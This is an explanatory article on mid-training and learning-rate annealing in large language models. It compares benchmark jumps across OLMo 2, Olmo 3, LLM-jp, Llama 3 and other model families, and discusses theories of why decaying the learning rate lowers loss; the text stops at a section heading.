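# Capability jumps from mid-training and annealing on curated data

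## What is mid-training, and why do developers change the data near the end?

Mid-training is a late stage in training a large language model. The model still learns by predicting the next piece of text, but its developers replace much of the ordinary web text with a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of mathematics, computer code, worked reasoning, and questions with answers. In most recipes they also lower the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model, to near zero. Scores on standard tests often rise sharply during this stage, even when it takes up only a few per cent of the training run. Because developers change several things at once, it is hard to tell which change caused the rise.

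### How developers train and test a base model

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers cut the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual text. For a text of N tokens it is

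L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

so a token with a high predicted probability adds little to the loss, and a token with a probability near zero adds a great deal. At each step the training software works out which small change of the weights would reduce the loss on a batch of text, and moves the weights in that direction. The learning rate scales the move. From time to time developers save the weights. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and they can test it, or restart training from it with different data or a different learning rate.

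Pretraining is the first and longest stage, and covers trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. In post-training, the last stage, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), train it on human or automated preferences, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones. Mid-training comes between the two and still produces a base model, meaning a model without post-training.

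A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. In few-shot evaluation, evaluators therefore usually put a few solved examples before the test question, which makes an answer in the same style the likely continuation. The three benchmarks that matter most here are GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic; MATH, which has harder competition problems; and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GSM8K and MATH each have a public training split as well as test questions.

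### From continued pretraining to a planned final stage

Developers were training models in successive stages on different text before the term "mid-training" existed. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, cites as a forerunner *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on adapting language models to particular domains and tasks. This practice, continued pretraining, usually starts from a finished model, often another organisation's, and trains it further on text from one field. Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, contrasts it with mid-training, which developers plan as part of the original run, but concedes that the boundary is blurry and the methods nearly the same. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, distinguish the two by whether developers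 keep a share of the earlier data and carry over the learning rate from the main run. They write that mid-training does both, while continued pretraining need do neither and may leave the model with less general ability.

A change in learning-rate schedules helped to turn the late stage into a distinct part of the run. Under the cosine schedule, then the usual choice, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve for nearly the whole of training. Developers have to fix the length of the run in advance, since the experiments in *MiniCPM* (2024), a report on small language models, gave the lowest loss only when the curve reached its minimum at the final step. MiniCPM's developers proposed a warmup-stable-decay schedule instead. If η is the maximum learning rate, then the rate at step s is

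- (s/W) · η during a short warmup that ends at step W,
- η during the long stable phase, from W to T,
- f(s − T) · η during the decay, from T to the last step S, where f is a decreasing function.

In trials on a 36-million-parameter model, the loss fell steeply once the learning rate began to decay, and ended at or below the loss from the cosine schedule. Decaying over about 10% of the tokens was enough, but 2.5% was too little.

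The MiniCPM team tested which data to use in the last stretch of training. They took a stable-phase checkpoint of a 2.4-billion-parameter model and decayed its learning rate in two ways, once on ordinary pretraining data and once with high-quality text and fine-tuning data mixed in. Both versions then went through the same 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. The model with the enriched decay scored 42.3 on GSM8K, against 27.7 for the other, and 50.9 on MMLU, against 44.6, but MATH hardly changed (5.4 against 5.1). To test whether more fine-tuning could produce the same gains, the team doubled it from 6 to 12 billion tokens for a 1.2-billion-parameter model after an ordinary decay. Most scores were still lower than those from the enriched decay. GSM8K was an exception, at 34.4 with the longer fine-tuning and 31.8 with the enriched decay, so the smaller model's results don't support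 the advantage of enriched decay on the benchmark where the larger model gained most.

Many developers have since adopted some version of this recipe, though not always openly. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data (requests paired with suitable responses). The Index developers trained two versions of a 1.9-billion-parameter model, each with a decay phase of 400 billion tokens, that differ only in whether pretraining included this data.

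### One name, several definitions

Walsh and colleagues trace the name "mid-training" to OpenAI and to Microsoft's Phi-3 family of small models. Neither used it in quite the same sense as the OLMo 2 team. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) advertised "novel mid-training and post-training techniques" for customers with large private datasets. Its example was a model for the legal software company Harvey, to which OpenAI added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Today that could equally be called continued pretraining. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the term for a stage in training the phi-3.5 models, when Microsoft added more multilingual and long text and extended their context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), mid-training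 again extends the context, this time to 16,000 tokens.

Two surveys from October 2025 define mid-training differently. Tu and colleagues define it by its place and purpose. It keeps the next-token prediction objective, strengthens chosen skills with curated data, and retains enough general text to preserve the model's existing abilities. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, define it by what developers change: the data, the learning-rate schedule and the context length, possibly over several phases. *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on using reinforcement learning to guide mid-training, describes it more narrowly as better data and a falling learning rate, and treats "annealing" as a synonym. The definition affects which models count. Mo and colleagues list the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with two context-extension phases of 60 billion tokens each and no annealing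 stage. This is mid-training under their definition, but it is doubtful that it counts under the narrower one.

"Annealing" and "mid-training" are better kept separate, since annealing strictly means only lowering the learning rate. A developer can anneal a model on unchanged web text, or change the data without lowering the rate. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a recipe that includes 6.5 trillion tokens of high-quality data at a constant learning rate, before any decay, so that the order of the data isn't tied to changes in the rate.

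### Inside one mix: Olmo 3

Few developers publish their late-stage data in full. The Allen Institute does, and its recipe for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, shows what such a mix contains. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-training on 100 billion, then a separate stage to extend the context. The mid-training data, called the Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, has less than 2% as many tokens as the pretraining data. Because the mix holds almost exactly 100 billion tokens, each component's percentage below is also its size in billions of tokens.

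| Kind of text | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4% | Highest-quality tenth of the pretraining web data; a new crawl weighted towards science |
| Code | 20.0% | Filtered educational code; Python rewritten by a language model |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% | Generated problems and solutions; rewritten mathematical web pages |
| Question-and-answer text | 13.9% | Questions generated from Reddit, Wikipedia and other web text |
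| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | Long worked solutions, mainly in mathematics and code |
| Instructions | 6.1% | Requests with responses, from the Flan and Tülu 3 collections |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% | Academic documents converted to plain text |

The developers label about 57% of the mix "synthetic", meaning that a language model or a program wrote or reworked it. For the question-and-answer portion, GPT-4o mini turned posts and comments from academically relevant Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions in seven formats, and a Qwen model wrote reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Another Qwen model rewrote mathematical web pages into cleaner explanations. One of the mathematics sets was generated from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with 100 new problems for each. Some of the reasoning traces come from puzzles whose answers a short Python program can check, so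 the team could discard traces that ended in a wrong answer. The developers included the web pages and PDFs so that the mix would not differ too much from the pretraining text.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested two deliberately unbalanced mixes of 100 billion tokens to measure how much the proportions matter. When they left out mathematics, code and reasoning traces, the model scored 27.5 on mathematics benchmarks, against 57.3 for the final mix. When they left out question-and-answer text and instructions instead, the mathematics score rose to 60.8, but the score on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology fell from 77.4 to 69.6. The same base model can therefore score well or poorly on mathematics depending on what its developers chose for the last 2% of training, and the final mix is a compromise between groups of benchmarks.

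### A late stage of more than six trillion tokens

The late stage is no longer always small. It took up about a quarter of the training run (6.58 trillion of 26.68 trillion tokens) for Soofi S, a German-English model that a publicly funded German consortium trained between March and May 2026. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) call this whole stage "annealing". After 20 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, they trained on 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality data while lowering the rate to a hundredth of its peak, then on another 1.58 trillion at that low rate. They also tried a final decay to zero over about 0.3 trillion tokens, but discarded the result because it brought no clear gain.

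The mix for this stage contained about 6.3 trillion tokens, some of which the run used more than once. English web text made up 36.4% of it, down from 50.3% in the first stage, while German rose from 7.2% to 15.3%. About 0.93 trillion tokens, or 15%, were instruction-type data, which developers used to reserve for supervised fine-tuning, with examples from mathematics, programming, science, finance, safety and software tool use. (The main text gives 8.5% because it counts part of this data under reasoning.) The instruction-type data is more than nine times the size of the entire Dolmino mix.

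Unlike the earlier recipes, Soofi S already included about 1.57 trillion tokens of instruction-type data in its first stage, and its share of mathematics fell slightly in the late stage, from 6.0% to 5.2%. OLMo 2 switched abruptly to curated data, since over 95% of its pretraining text came from the web. In a run like that of Soofi S the change is gradual, so a later rise in scores cannot simply be attributed to the model's first exposure to questions and answers.

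### Why the best data comes last

Developers change the data near the end partly because good worked problems are scarce compared with web text, and they believe scarce data helps most when the model trains on it while the learning rate is falling. Droste and colleagues describe their ordering as "breadth while the learning rate is high, concentration while it decays". MiniCPM's developers added that a small dataset spread over a run with no fixed end would repeat many times, which might do harm. It is plausible that scarce data helps most late in training, but the comparison by MiniCPM's developers does not establish it. They showed that fine-tuning data helps more in the decay phase than in fine-tuning alone. They did not train a model with the same data spread evenly over the stable phase, which would show whether late is better than early. Research on memorisation offers some indirect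 support. Ettinger and colleagues concentrated their search for leaked test questions on the mid-training data because earlier studies had found that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

Changing the data in the late stage also takes relatively little compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the main pretraining took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and a further 35 days on 1,024. Mid-training took about a day and a half, including two full runs, merging their weights and the evaluations. A team can go back to the same checkpoint and try another mix, whereas repeating the whole run for each mix would take too much compute. Wolfe describes research in which the developers repeated only the final 10–20% of training, leaving out one data source at a time to see what each contributed. Walsh and colleagues went further with the microanneal, a short annealing run on a candidate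 dataset mixed with web text. The standard microanneal for Olmo 3 used 5 billion tokens of each, and the team compared the result with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five.

Experiments that take little compute make it easy to repair a particular weakness. Walsh and colleagues report that early versions of OLMo 2 did worse than comparable models on GSM8K, so they curated data to improve that score. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it means that developers choose late-stage data partly to improve scores on some of the benchmarks that outsiders use to judge that stage.

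The last reason to change the data is to prepare the model for post-training. Droste and colleagues argue that instruction-type text in the late stage makes the move to supervised fine-tuning less abrupt. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which about 1% of such data reduced the amount of fine-tuning needed later and made reinforcement learning more effective. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) examines how far a base model's abilities predict the results of post-training. It cites controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning helped most on tasks near the edge of what the model could already do, and others in which extra training on text rich in certain reasoning behaviours let a model keep improving where it had previously levelled off. On this view, developers should choose mid-training data that teaches the component skills reinforcement learning will later combine, even if another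 mix would give the base model higher scores.

In practice the two aims often coincide, since data meant to prepare a model for post-training can also raise the base model's scores. Ettinger and colleagues tested one of their candidate mixes with and without reasoning traces and instructions, keeping the total size the same. Including this data raised the base model's average from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7, before any post-training.

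There are four possible explanations for such a jump. The lower learning rate may let the weights settle, so abilities the model already had show up more reliably. The curated text may have made the model familiar with the format of benchmark questions and answers. Test questions, or near copies of them, may have leaked into the training data. Or the model may have gained a new capability and can now solve problems that the earlier checkpoint could not solve with any reasonable prompting or light adaptation.

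## How large are the jumps, and do they shrink in larger models?

The jumps are largest in mathematics, where a late stage that uses little more than 1% of the training tokens can more than double a model's score. OLMo 2 is useful for measuring the jumps because Walsh and colleagues tested two of its models on the same nine benchmarks just before and just after mid-training.

### OLMo 2 before and after

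The team pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens. They then trained it three times from that checkpoint, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different order, and averaged the three sets of weights. Each run used 1.25% as many tokens as pretraining, and all three together used 3.75%. The team pretrained the 13-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. Its final version averages the weights from three runs on 100 billion tokens each and one on 300 billion, which together equal 12% of its pretraining tokens.

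| Benchmark | Skill tested | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 24.1 → 67.5 (+43.4) | 37.3 → 75.1 (+37.8) |
| DROP | Counting and calculating from a passage | 40.7 → 60.8 (+20.1) | 49.6 → 70.7 (+21.1) |
| Natural Questions | Recall of facts | 29.0 → 36.9 (+7.9) | 34.6 → 46.7 (+12.1) |
| ARC Challenge | School science | 72.6 → 79.8 (+7.2) | 80.2 → 83.5 (+3.3) |
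| AGIEval | Questions from human exams | 44.6 → 50.4 (+5.8) | 48.2 → 54.2 (+6.0) |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 59.8 → 63.7 (+3.9) | 63.4 → 67.5 (+4.1) |
| MMLU Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 27.4 → 31.0 (+3.6) | 31.2 → 35.1 (+3.9) |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest continuation of a scene | 81.3 → 83.8 (+2.5) | 84.8 → 86.4 (+1.6) |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 75.8 → 77.2 (+1.4) | 79.4 → 81.5 (+2.1) |
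| Average | | 50.6 → 61.2 (+10.6) | 56.5 → 66.8 (+10.3) |

After mid-training, the 7B model had a higher average score than the 13B model had at the end of pretraining. But GSM8K and DROP account for about two-thirds of the total gain at either size, and the other seven benchmarks rose by less than 5 points on average. Lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the smaller gains. The 7B model got 73% of MMLU Pro wrong before mid-training, yet gained less than 4 points there. Mid-training cut its error rate by 57% on GSM8K, 10% on MMLU and 5% on MMLU Pro.

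The team had set out to improve GSM8K scores, and mathematics made up about a fifth of the 50-billion-token mix. The mathematics probably raised DROP scores too, since many DROP questions need arithmetic. In trial runs, adding mathematics to a mix of web pages, code and reference texts raised the average on a group of question-answering tests that includes DROP from 63.8 to 69.7. Adding instruction data alone raised it only to 64.1. The team had also looked at 200 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions while choosing its data. It did not consult AGIEval or MMLU Pro, so their gains of about 4 to 6 points are a better guide to how mid-training affects skills that developers are not measuring.

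Programming scores also rose more when the team aimed to improve code, as the Olmo 3 team did and the OLMo 2 team did not. Ettinger and colleagues tested both generations on the same programming benchmarks and found that mid-training raised OLMo 2 7B from 7.1 to 10.4 and Olmo 3 7B from 19.8 to 31.9. Their tests also show that averaging the weights of separate runs contributed little to OLMo 2 7B's jump in mathematics. On a group of mathematics benchmarks, the pretrained checkpoint scored 12.7, single mid-training runs scored between 40.4 and 41.4, and the averaged model scored 41.7.

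Mid-training can also produce jumps in skills it did not target. *How2Everything* (2026) introduced a benchmark for writing how-to procedures almost a year after the release of OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, so the Allen Institute could not have chosen its data with this benchmark in mind. The model's score rose only from 12.5 to 17.7 over the last 60% of pretraining, then reached 35.5 after mid-training. However, the mid-training mix included instruction data and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and much of that text resembles how-to writing.

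Other teams have measured jumps of similar size with their own data. *Large-Scale Diverse Synthesis for Mid-Training* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 34.0 to 65.7 on GSM8K, and from 6.5 to 22.5 on MATH, after training on generated questions with worked answers. When the same model was mid-trained on filtered educational web pages instead, its GSM8K score fell slightly to 31.5, so further training on good web text was not enough. In *ArchSpace* (2026), one model rose from 27.9 to 46.3 on the Olmo 3 test suite without its code section, and another with a different architecture rose from 26.2 to 40.5. The developers tuned the recipe for the first model and reused it unchanged for the second, which suggests that most of the gain does not depend on careful tuning. However, they allowed longer inputs in the later tests, so the before-and-after scores are not perfectly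 comparable.

### The same data on Japanese models

The closest replication of OLMo 2 comes from LLM-jp, a Japanese project that builds open models with strong Japanese. In *An Examination of OLMo2-Based Mid-Training for LLM-jp Models*, Eguchi, Hosokara and Nakayama (2025) used the Allen Institute's published data to mid-train two of the project's models, with 1.3 and 7.7 billion parameters. Both had already been trained on 19.5 trillion tokens of English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, almost five times as many as OLMo 2 7B, so the experiment tests whether the data works on models with a quite different training history.

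The team rebuilt the three OLMo 2 mixes of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens, which came to about 56, 115 and 338 billion with LLM-jp's tokenizer. They trained each model on each mix under two schedules, one in which the learning rate fell linearly to zero, as it had for OLMo 2, and one in which it stayed at its final pretraining value. They compared the results on twelve benchmarks.

The 7.7B model did best after 50 billion tokens at the fixed learning rate. It improved on all twelve benchmarks, and its GSM8K score rose from 14.86 to 51.25. When the team repeated this run with other random seeds, the best one reached 53.53, and averaging the weights of the runs gave 59.06. The 1.3B model did best after 300 billion tokens, also at the fixed rate. It improved on ten of the twelve, and its GSM8K score rose from 1.17 to 27.90, or to 30.17 with weight averaging.

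These results show that the jump on GSM8K isn't unique to OLMo 2. The smallest mix was less than 0.3% the size of the data the models had already seen, yet it more than tripled the larger model's score. The scores of 30.17 and 59.06 don't isolate the effect of model size, because the smaller model needed six times as many tokens per run to reach its best result. Averaging also helped more here than for OLMo 2 7B, adding 5.5 points to the best single run of the 7.7B model.

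### Why more data can lower the score

On GSM8K, the 7.7B model did worse when it trained on more of the same kind of data. Its score fell most steeply at the fixed learning rate.

| Mix | Mathematics in the mix | Passes over the mathematics | GSM8K, fixed rate | GSM8K, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50B tokens | 20.5%, or about 11 billion tokens | 1 | 51.25 | 46.85 |
| 300B tokens | 13.5%, or about 46 billion tokens | 4 | 17.74 | 34.04 |

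After 300 billion tokens at the fixed rate, the model had lost nearly all of its gain. The loss was not general, since the size of the mix changed scores on the other eleven benchmarks by at most about 2 points.

Dilution of the mathematics data is one possible cause. The Allen Institute had only 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, and even with four passes over them, mathematics' share of the largest mix fell by a third. Much of the difference went to academic papers, which grew from 6% to 19% of the mix. But the model still saw about four times as much mathematics in total, and a smaller share doesn't seem to do much harm by itself. In microanneals by Walsh and colleagues, the smallest on 576 million tokens, cutting mathematics from 35% to about 12% of the mix lowered the score on their GSM8K sample by only 2.5 points.

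The 1.3B model's results also count against this explanation. Its score dipped between 50 and 100 billion tokens, but under both schedules it was higher at 300 billion than at 50 billion. The mixes were identical, so their composition cannot explain why one model improved and the other got worse. Repetition might explain it, because a larger model can memorise repeated problems more easily. It may stop learning anything general from them after the first pass or two, while the smaller model may still benefit from the third and fourth. The study did not test this.

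There is also evidence that the 300-billion-token mix can be harmless in a larger model. Ai2's announcement, *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), reports that the developers trained the model on the 100-billion-token mix in three runs and on the 300-billion-token mix in one, with the learning rate falling to zero. Ettinger and colleagues later tested the four runs separately. The three shorter runs scored between 51.5 and 51.9 on mathematics and the longer one scored 51.9, so tripling the tokens neither helped nor hurt. Dilution and repetition therefore can't be enough to cause the damage, even together.

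The learning rate matters. On the same data, the LLM-jp model lost 33.5 points at the fixed rate and 12.8 when the rate fell to zero. At a fixed rate, each batch of text changes the weights about as much as the last, so the final checkpoint may happen to have a poor set of weights. *Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this pattern at the Chinese company Ant Group, where the average score in one long mid-training run rose, levelled off and then declined. The paper suggests that the model learns less and less from a fixed body of text, and that random fluctuations carry the weights away from nearby settings with a lower loss. Averaging several checkpoints can correct the second problem but not the first. Eguchi and colleagues averaged only runs from the best setting for each model. If they had also averaged several 300-billion-token runs of the 7.7B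 model, they could have told how much of its drop in score came from fluctuation.

Another possibility is that the model could still solve the problems but no longer wrote its answers in the format the scoring program expected. Ettinger and colleagues saw a GSM8K score drop from 49.43 to zero largely for this reason, after their model picked up special formatting markers from its training data. A formatting problem would explain why one benchmark fell so far while the others hardly moved, but Eguchi and colleagues do not report what the wrong answers looked like, so the cause remains open. Developers have to find the best amount of mid-training by trial. In *PRISM* (2026), for example, the gains of a 3-billion-parameter model levelled off after roughly 15 to 27 billion tokens.

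### Llama 3 and the case for shrinking jumps

A 2024 result suggests that very large models gain almost nothing. Meta added the training splits of GSM8K and MATH to the annealing data of its Llama 3 models. The 8-billion-parameter model's scores improved by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH (presumably percentage points), but the 405-billion-parameter model's improvement was negligible. Meta took this to mean that its largest model could already reason well and learn a task from examples in its prompt, so it did not need training problems of the same type. Meta kept the training splits of common benchmarks out of the annealing data for the models it released.

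The result could have at least two other explanations. The larger model may have had too few errors left to improve much, or mid-training may do less for larger models, whatever they already know. The first might account for GSM8K, but it explains MATH poorly. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of the 405B model, scored 81.2 on GSM8K and only 40.2 on MATH, so even a much better model would have had plenty of room to improve on MATH.

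Meta's explanation fits both benchmarks, but its experiment was narrow. Both training splits are small, and OLMo 2's version of the GSM8K split has less than 3 million tokens. That is enough to show a model what the questions look like and how to set out an answer. A very large model can learn this from a few examples in the prompt, so unsurprisingly the extra problems made no difference. OLMo 2's developers used thousands of times as much mathematical data, most of it newly generated, and Meta's test can't show what a 405B model would gain from a mix like that.

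### Five families of models, tested at each stage

A better way to test the effect of model size is to follow several model families through their late training stages on the same benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues did this for their own models and three other open families: Marin (Stanford), Apertus (Switzerland) and K2 V2 (LLM360). Their mathematics average combines GSM8K, a variant of GSM8K with altered names and numbers, and MATH. The table gives the scores at the end of main pretraining and after the late stages, excluding Olmo 3's separate long-context stage.

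| Model | Tokens in the late stages | Mathematics average | MATH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.15 trillion | 12.7 → 41.7 (+29.0) | 5.6 → 19.1 (+13.5) |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.6 trillion | 33.2 → 53.9 (+20.7) | 13.6 → 31.0 (+17.4) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.1 trillion | 23.5 → 59.8 (+36.3) | 12.2 → 41.4 (+29.2) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.2 trillion | 48.4 → 69.7 (+21.3) | 26.7 → 46.9 (+20.2) |
| Marin 8B | 1.3 trillion | 11.2 → 40.5 (+29.3) | 4.7 → 23.2 (+18.5) |
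| Marin 32B | 1.1 trillion | 25.8 → 49.3 (+23.5) | 9.7 → 36.8 (+27.1) |
| Apertus 8B | 3 trillion | 19.2 → 29.3 (+10.1) | 7.3 → 12.9 (+5.6) |
| Apertus 70B | 3 trillion | 34.2 → 40.6 (+6.4) | 13.4 → 17.5 (+4.1) |
| K2 V2 70B | 2.7 trillion | 46.1 → 72.8 (+26.7) | 27.2 → 50.0 (+22.8) |

The larger model gained fewer points on the mathematics average in all four families with two sizes. But on MATH alone, the larger model gained more in OLMo 2 and Marin, and less in Olmo 3 and Apertus. If mid-training generally helped larger models less, they should also have gained less on this harder benchmark.

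Most of the decline in average-score gains disappears after adjusting for the larger models' higher starting scores. Late-stage training eliminated 33% of OLMo 2 7B's wrong answers and 31% of the 32B model's. For Marin, the shares were 33% and 32%. Olmo 3 and Apertus still show a modest decline, from 47% to 41% and from 12.5% to 9.7%. On GSM8K, the share rose slightly between OLMo 2 7B and 13B, from 57% to 60%. None of these comparisons is fully controlled. For example, OLMo 2 32B had four times as many mid-training tokens as the 7B model, although its single runs on 100 billion tokens came within about 2 points of its final score.

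K2 V2 is the strongest evidence that the jumps don't generally shrink in larger models. Before its late training stages, this 70-billion-parameter model was already as good at MATH as Olmo 3 32B had been at the same point, and it still gained almost 23 points on MATH. Its gains were as uneven as those of the smaller models. MMLU moved only from 75.2 to 75.6, code rose by 3 points, and the average on general question-answering tests fell from 77.1 to 69.4 before recovering to 75.6.

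How much a model already knows affects the size of the jump, even at the same parameter count. On the how-to benchmark in *How2Everything*, OLMo 2 32B gained 17.8 points from mid-training. Olmo 3 32B gained only 7.3, from 31.0 to 38.3, because it had learned much more during pretraining, and the two models finished within 3 points of each other. Readers comparing a small model with a large one can easily mistake this effect for an effect of size, since the larger model usually knows more when mid-training begins.

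Among small models, the jump often grows with size. On GSM8K, LLM-jp's 1.3B model gained at most 29 points and its 7.7B model 44. *SwaFlow* (2026) also found that the gains from 100 billion tokens of mid-training increased with size, in small language models that work on a different principle. On a benchmark like GSM8K, the gain probably rises with model size and then falls, because the smallest models can't yet make full use of the worked solutions and the largest have few errors left to correct.

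Very hard tests may show no jump. The finished Olmo 3 32B base model solved only 2.0% of the problems in a benchmark drawn from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, so mid-training can't have added more than about 2 points there. Part of a jump may also be lost in the next stage. When Olmo 3's developers extended the context window, the 32B model's mathematics average fell from 69.7 to 61.4, which reduced its gain over pretraining from 21 points to 13. The 7B model's average fell from 59.8 to 54.4.

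### Above 70 billion parameters

For models larger than K2 V2 and Apertus, there is little public evidence apart from Meta's remark about its 405B model. The companies with the strongest models do not appear to have published scores from immediately before and after mid-training for any of those models. Ant Group's study discloses more about its method, but its main experiments use a model with 7.9 billion parameters, of which only 1.3 billion are active for each token.

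It is therefore unknown whether the jump persists in models with several hundred billion parameters. Testing this will require harder benchmarks than GSM8K, on which K2 V2 already scores 90.9 as a base model.

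## How much of the jump comes from lowering the learning rate?

Lowering the learning rate accounts for most of OLMo 2's gain on multiple-choice tests, but for no measurable part of its gain in grade-school mathematics. Walsh and colleagues tested this with a control run in which they lowered the rate without changing the data. Although smaller steps slow learning, they help by reducing the effect of noise in training.

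### Why smaller steps lower the loss

The training software uses one batch of text at a time to estimate the best change to the weights. Each estimate combines the direction that would reduce the loss on all the data with an error specific to that batch. These errors hardly matter when the weights are far from a minimum, but close to one they keep pushing the weights away from it.

A model with a single weight x shows how lowering the learning rate can reduce the loss. Suppose the loss is γx²/2, a bowl with its lowest point at x = 0, where γ measures its steepness. At learning rate η, each step moves the weight towards zero by ηγx and adds a random error ηg, where g has variance σ². These two effects eventually balance, so the weight keeps fluctuating around zero and, for small η, the loss averages about ησ²/4. Further training at the same rate doesn't reduce this average, but halving the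 rate eventually halves it.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the advantage of large steps by comparing the loss to a river valley with steep hillsides and a river that runs gently downhill. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides but travel quickly downstream, while at a low rate they stay close to the river and barely move along it. The loss is the height of the river plus the height of the weights above it. Under simplifying assumptions, including a straight river, Wen and colleagues prove that the height above the river is proportional to the current learning rate. The distance travelled downstream is roughly proportional to the sum of the rates over all the steps so far. Most of the progress therefore happens during the long phase at a high rate, and it becomes visible in the loss when the decay brings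 the weights down towards the river.

They looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant learning rate, saved checkpoints after 20 and 25 billion tokens, and computed the loss for blends of the two sets of weights. The loss dipped between the checkpoints, as it would if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of the valley. Then they went back to the 20-billion-token checkpoint and lowered the learning rate over the next 5 billion tokens. When they blended the weights from the start and end of this run, the loss fell smoothly from the first checkpoint to the second.

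### What later work confirmed and corrected

Later experiments support the idea that decay mostly reveals progress the model has already made. *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) describes PACE, a method that keeps the learning rate constant and returns an average of the weights. On another 124-million-parameter GPT-2, ordinary runs that decayed at 50%, 75% or 100% of the token budget each ended at the loss PACE had reached by the same point without any decay.

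Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested the role of noise in another way. In their theory, the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size, because a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient. Enlarging the batches late in training should then work about as well as lowering the rate, and in their experiments the two gave comparable results. Wen and colleagues had analysed a simple optimiser without momentum. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends their theory to momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and finds that it helps mainly by making larger learning rates usable.

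Wen and colleagues' explanation of the valley is less secure. They proposed that predictable words, such as those that state facts, form the gentle river, and that words with many plausible alternatives form the steep hillsides. In a toy language of cities and their inhabitants' names, they showed that a city's steepness equals 1 − Σp², where p is the share of inhabitants with each name. The steepness is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.9 if there are ten equally common names. On this view, the model learns facts mainly while the learning rate is high, and lowering it mainly improves predictions where several words could follow.

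*Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) found the same valley in a small image classifier as in a language model with 160 million parameters, so the valley doesn't depend on anything special to language. The paper also discusses an alternative theory by Schaipp and co-authors, who noticed that standard mathematics for convex (bowl-shaped) losses predicts nearly the same loss curve. The sudden drop during decay is therefore not by itself evidence of a river valley. The difference between the two theories matters little for explaining the jump, because in both of them lowering the learning rate reduces the loss even when the data stays the same.

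Belloni and colleagues also found that the weights move into sharper regions during the decay, where a small change to them raises the loss more. This may make the model worse after later training. In *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models trained without decay did consistently better after supervised fine-tuning, even though models trained with it can look better beforehand. Some of annealing's gains in base-model scores may therefore disappear in post-training.

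### The drop depends on the rate before it

If decay mainly removes noise, a model trained at a higher learning rate should gain more from it. Walsh and colleagues tested this by training four versions of their 7-billion-parameter model for 300 billion tokens, with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012, and then lowering each rate to zero over 50 billion tokens. The versions with higher rates gained more, but the extra gain only made up for how far they had fallen behind during pretraining. All four ended at nearly the same loss, with the lowest setting slightly behind. The team repeated the comparison for two of the rates after 2 trillion tokens, this time annealing on 100 billion high-quality tokens, and the average scores on nine multiple-choice tasks were 73.8 and 73.9.

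The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes the same pattern in a comparison of three learning rate schedules. The warmup-stable-decay run had a higher loss during its constant phase, and its loss then dropped rapidly, but all three runs finished with essentially the same loss and similar benchmark scores. A developer can therefore produce a larger late jump just by keeping the learning rate high for longer, without ending up with a better model.

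OLMo 2's learning rate was already low when mid-training began. Pretraining followed a cosine curve designed to reach 10% of the peak rate after 5 trillion tokens, but the team stopped the 7B model at 4 trillion, when the rate was about 19% of its peak. Most of the gain from lowering the rate had already occurred. A model that starts its final stage at the full rate should benefit more from annealing alone than OLMo 2 did.

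### OLMo 2's control

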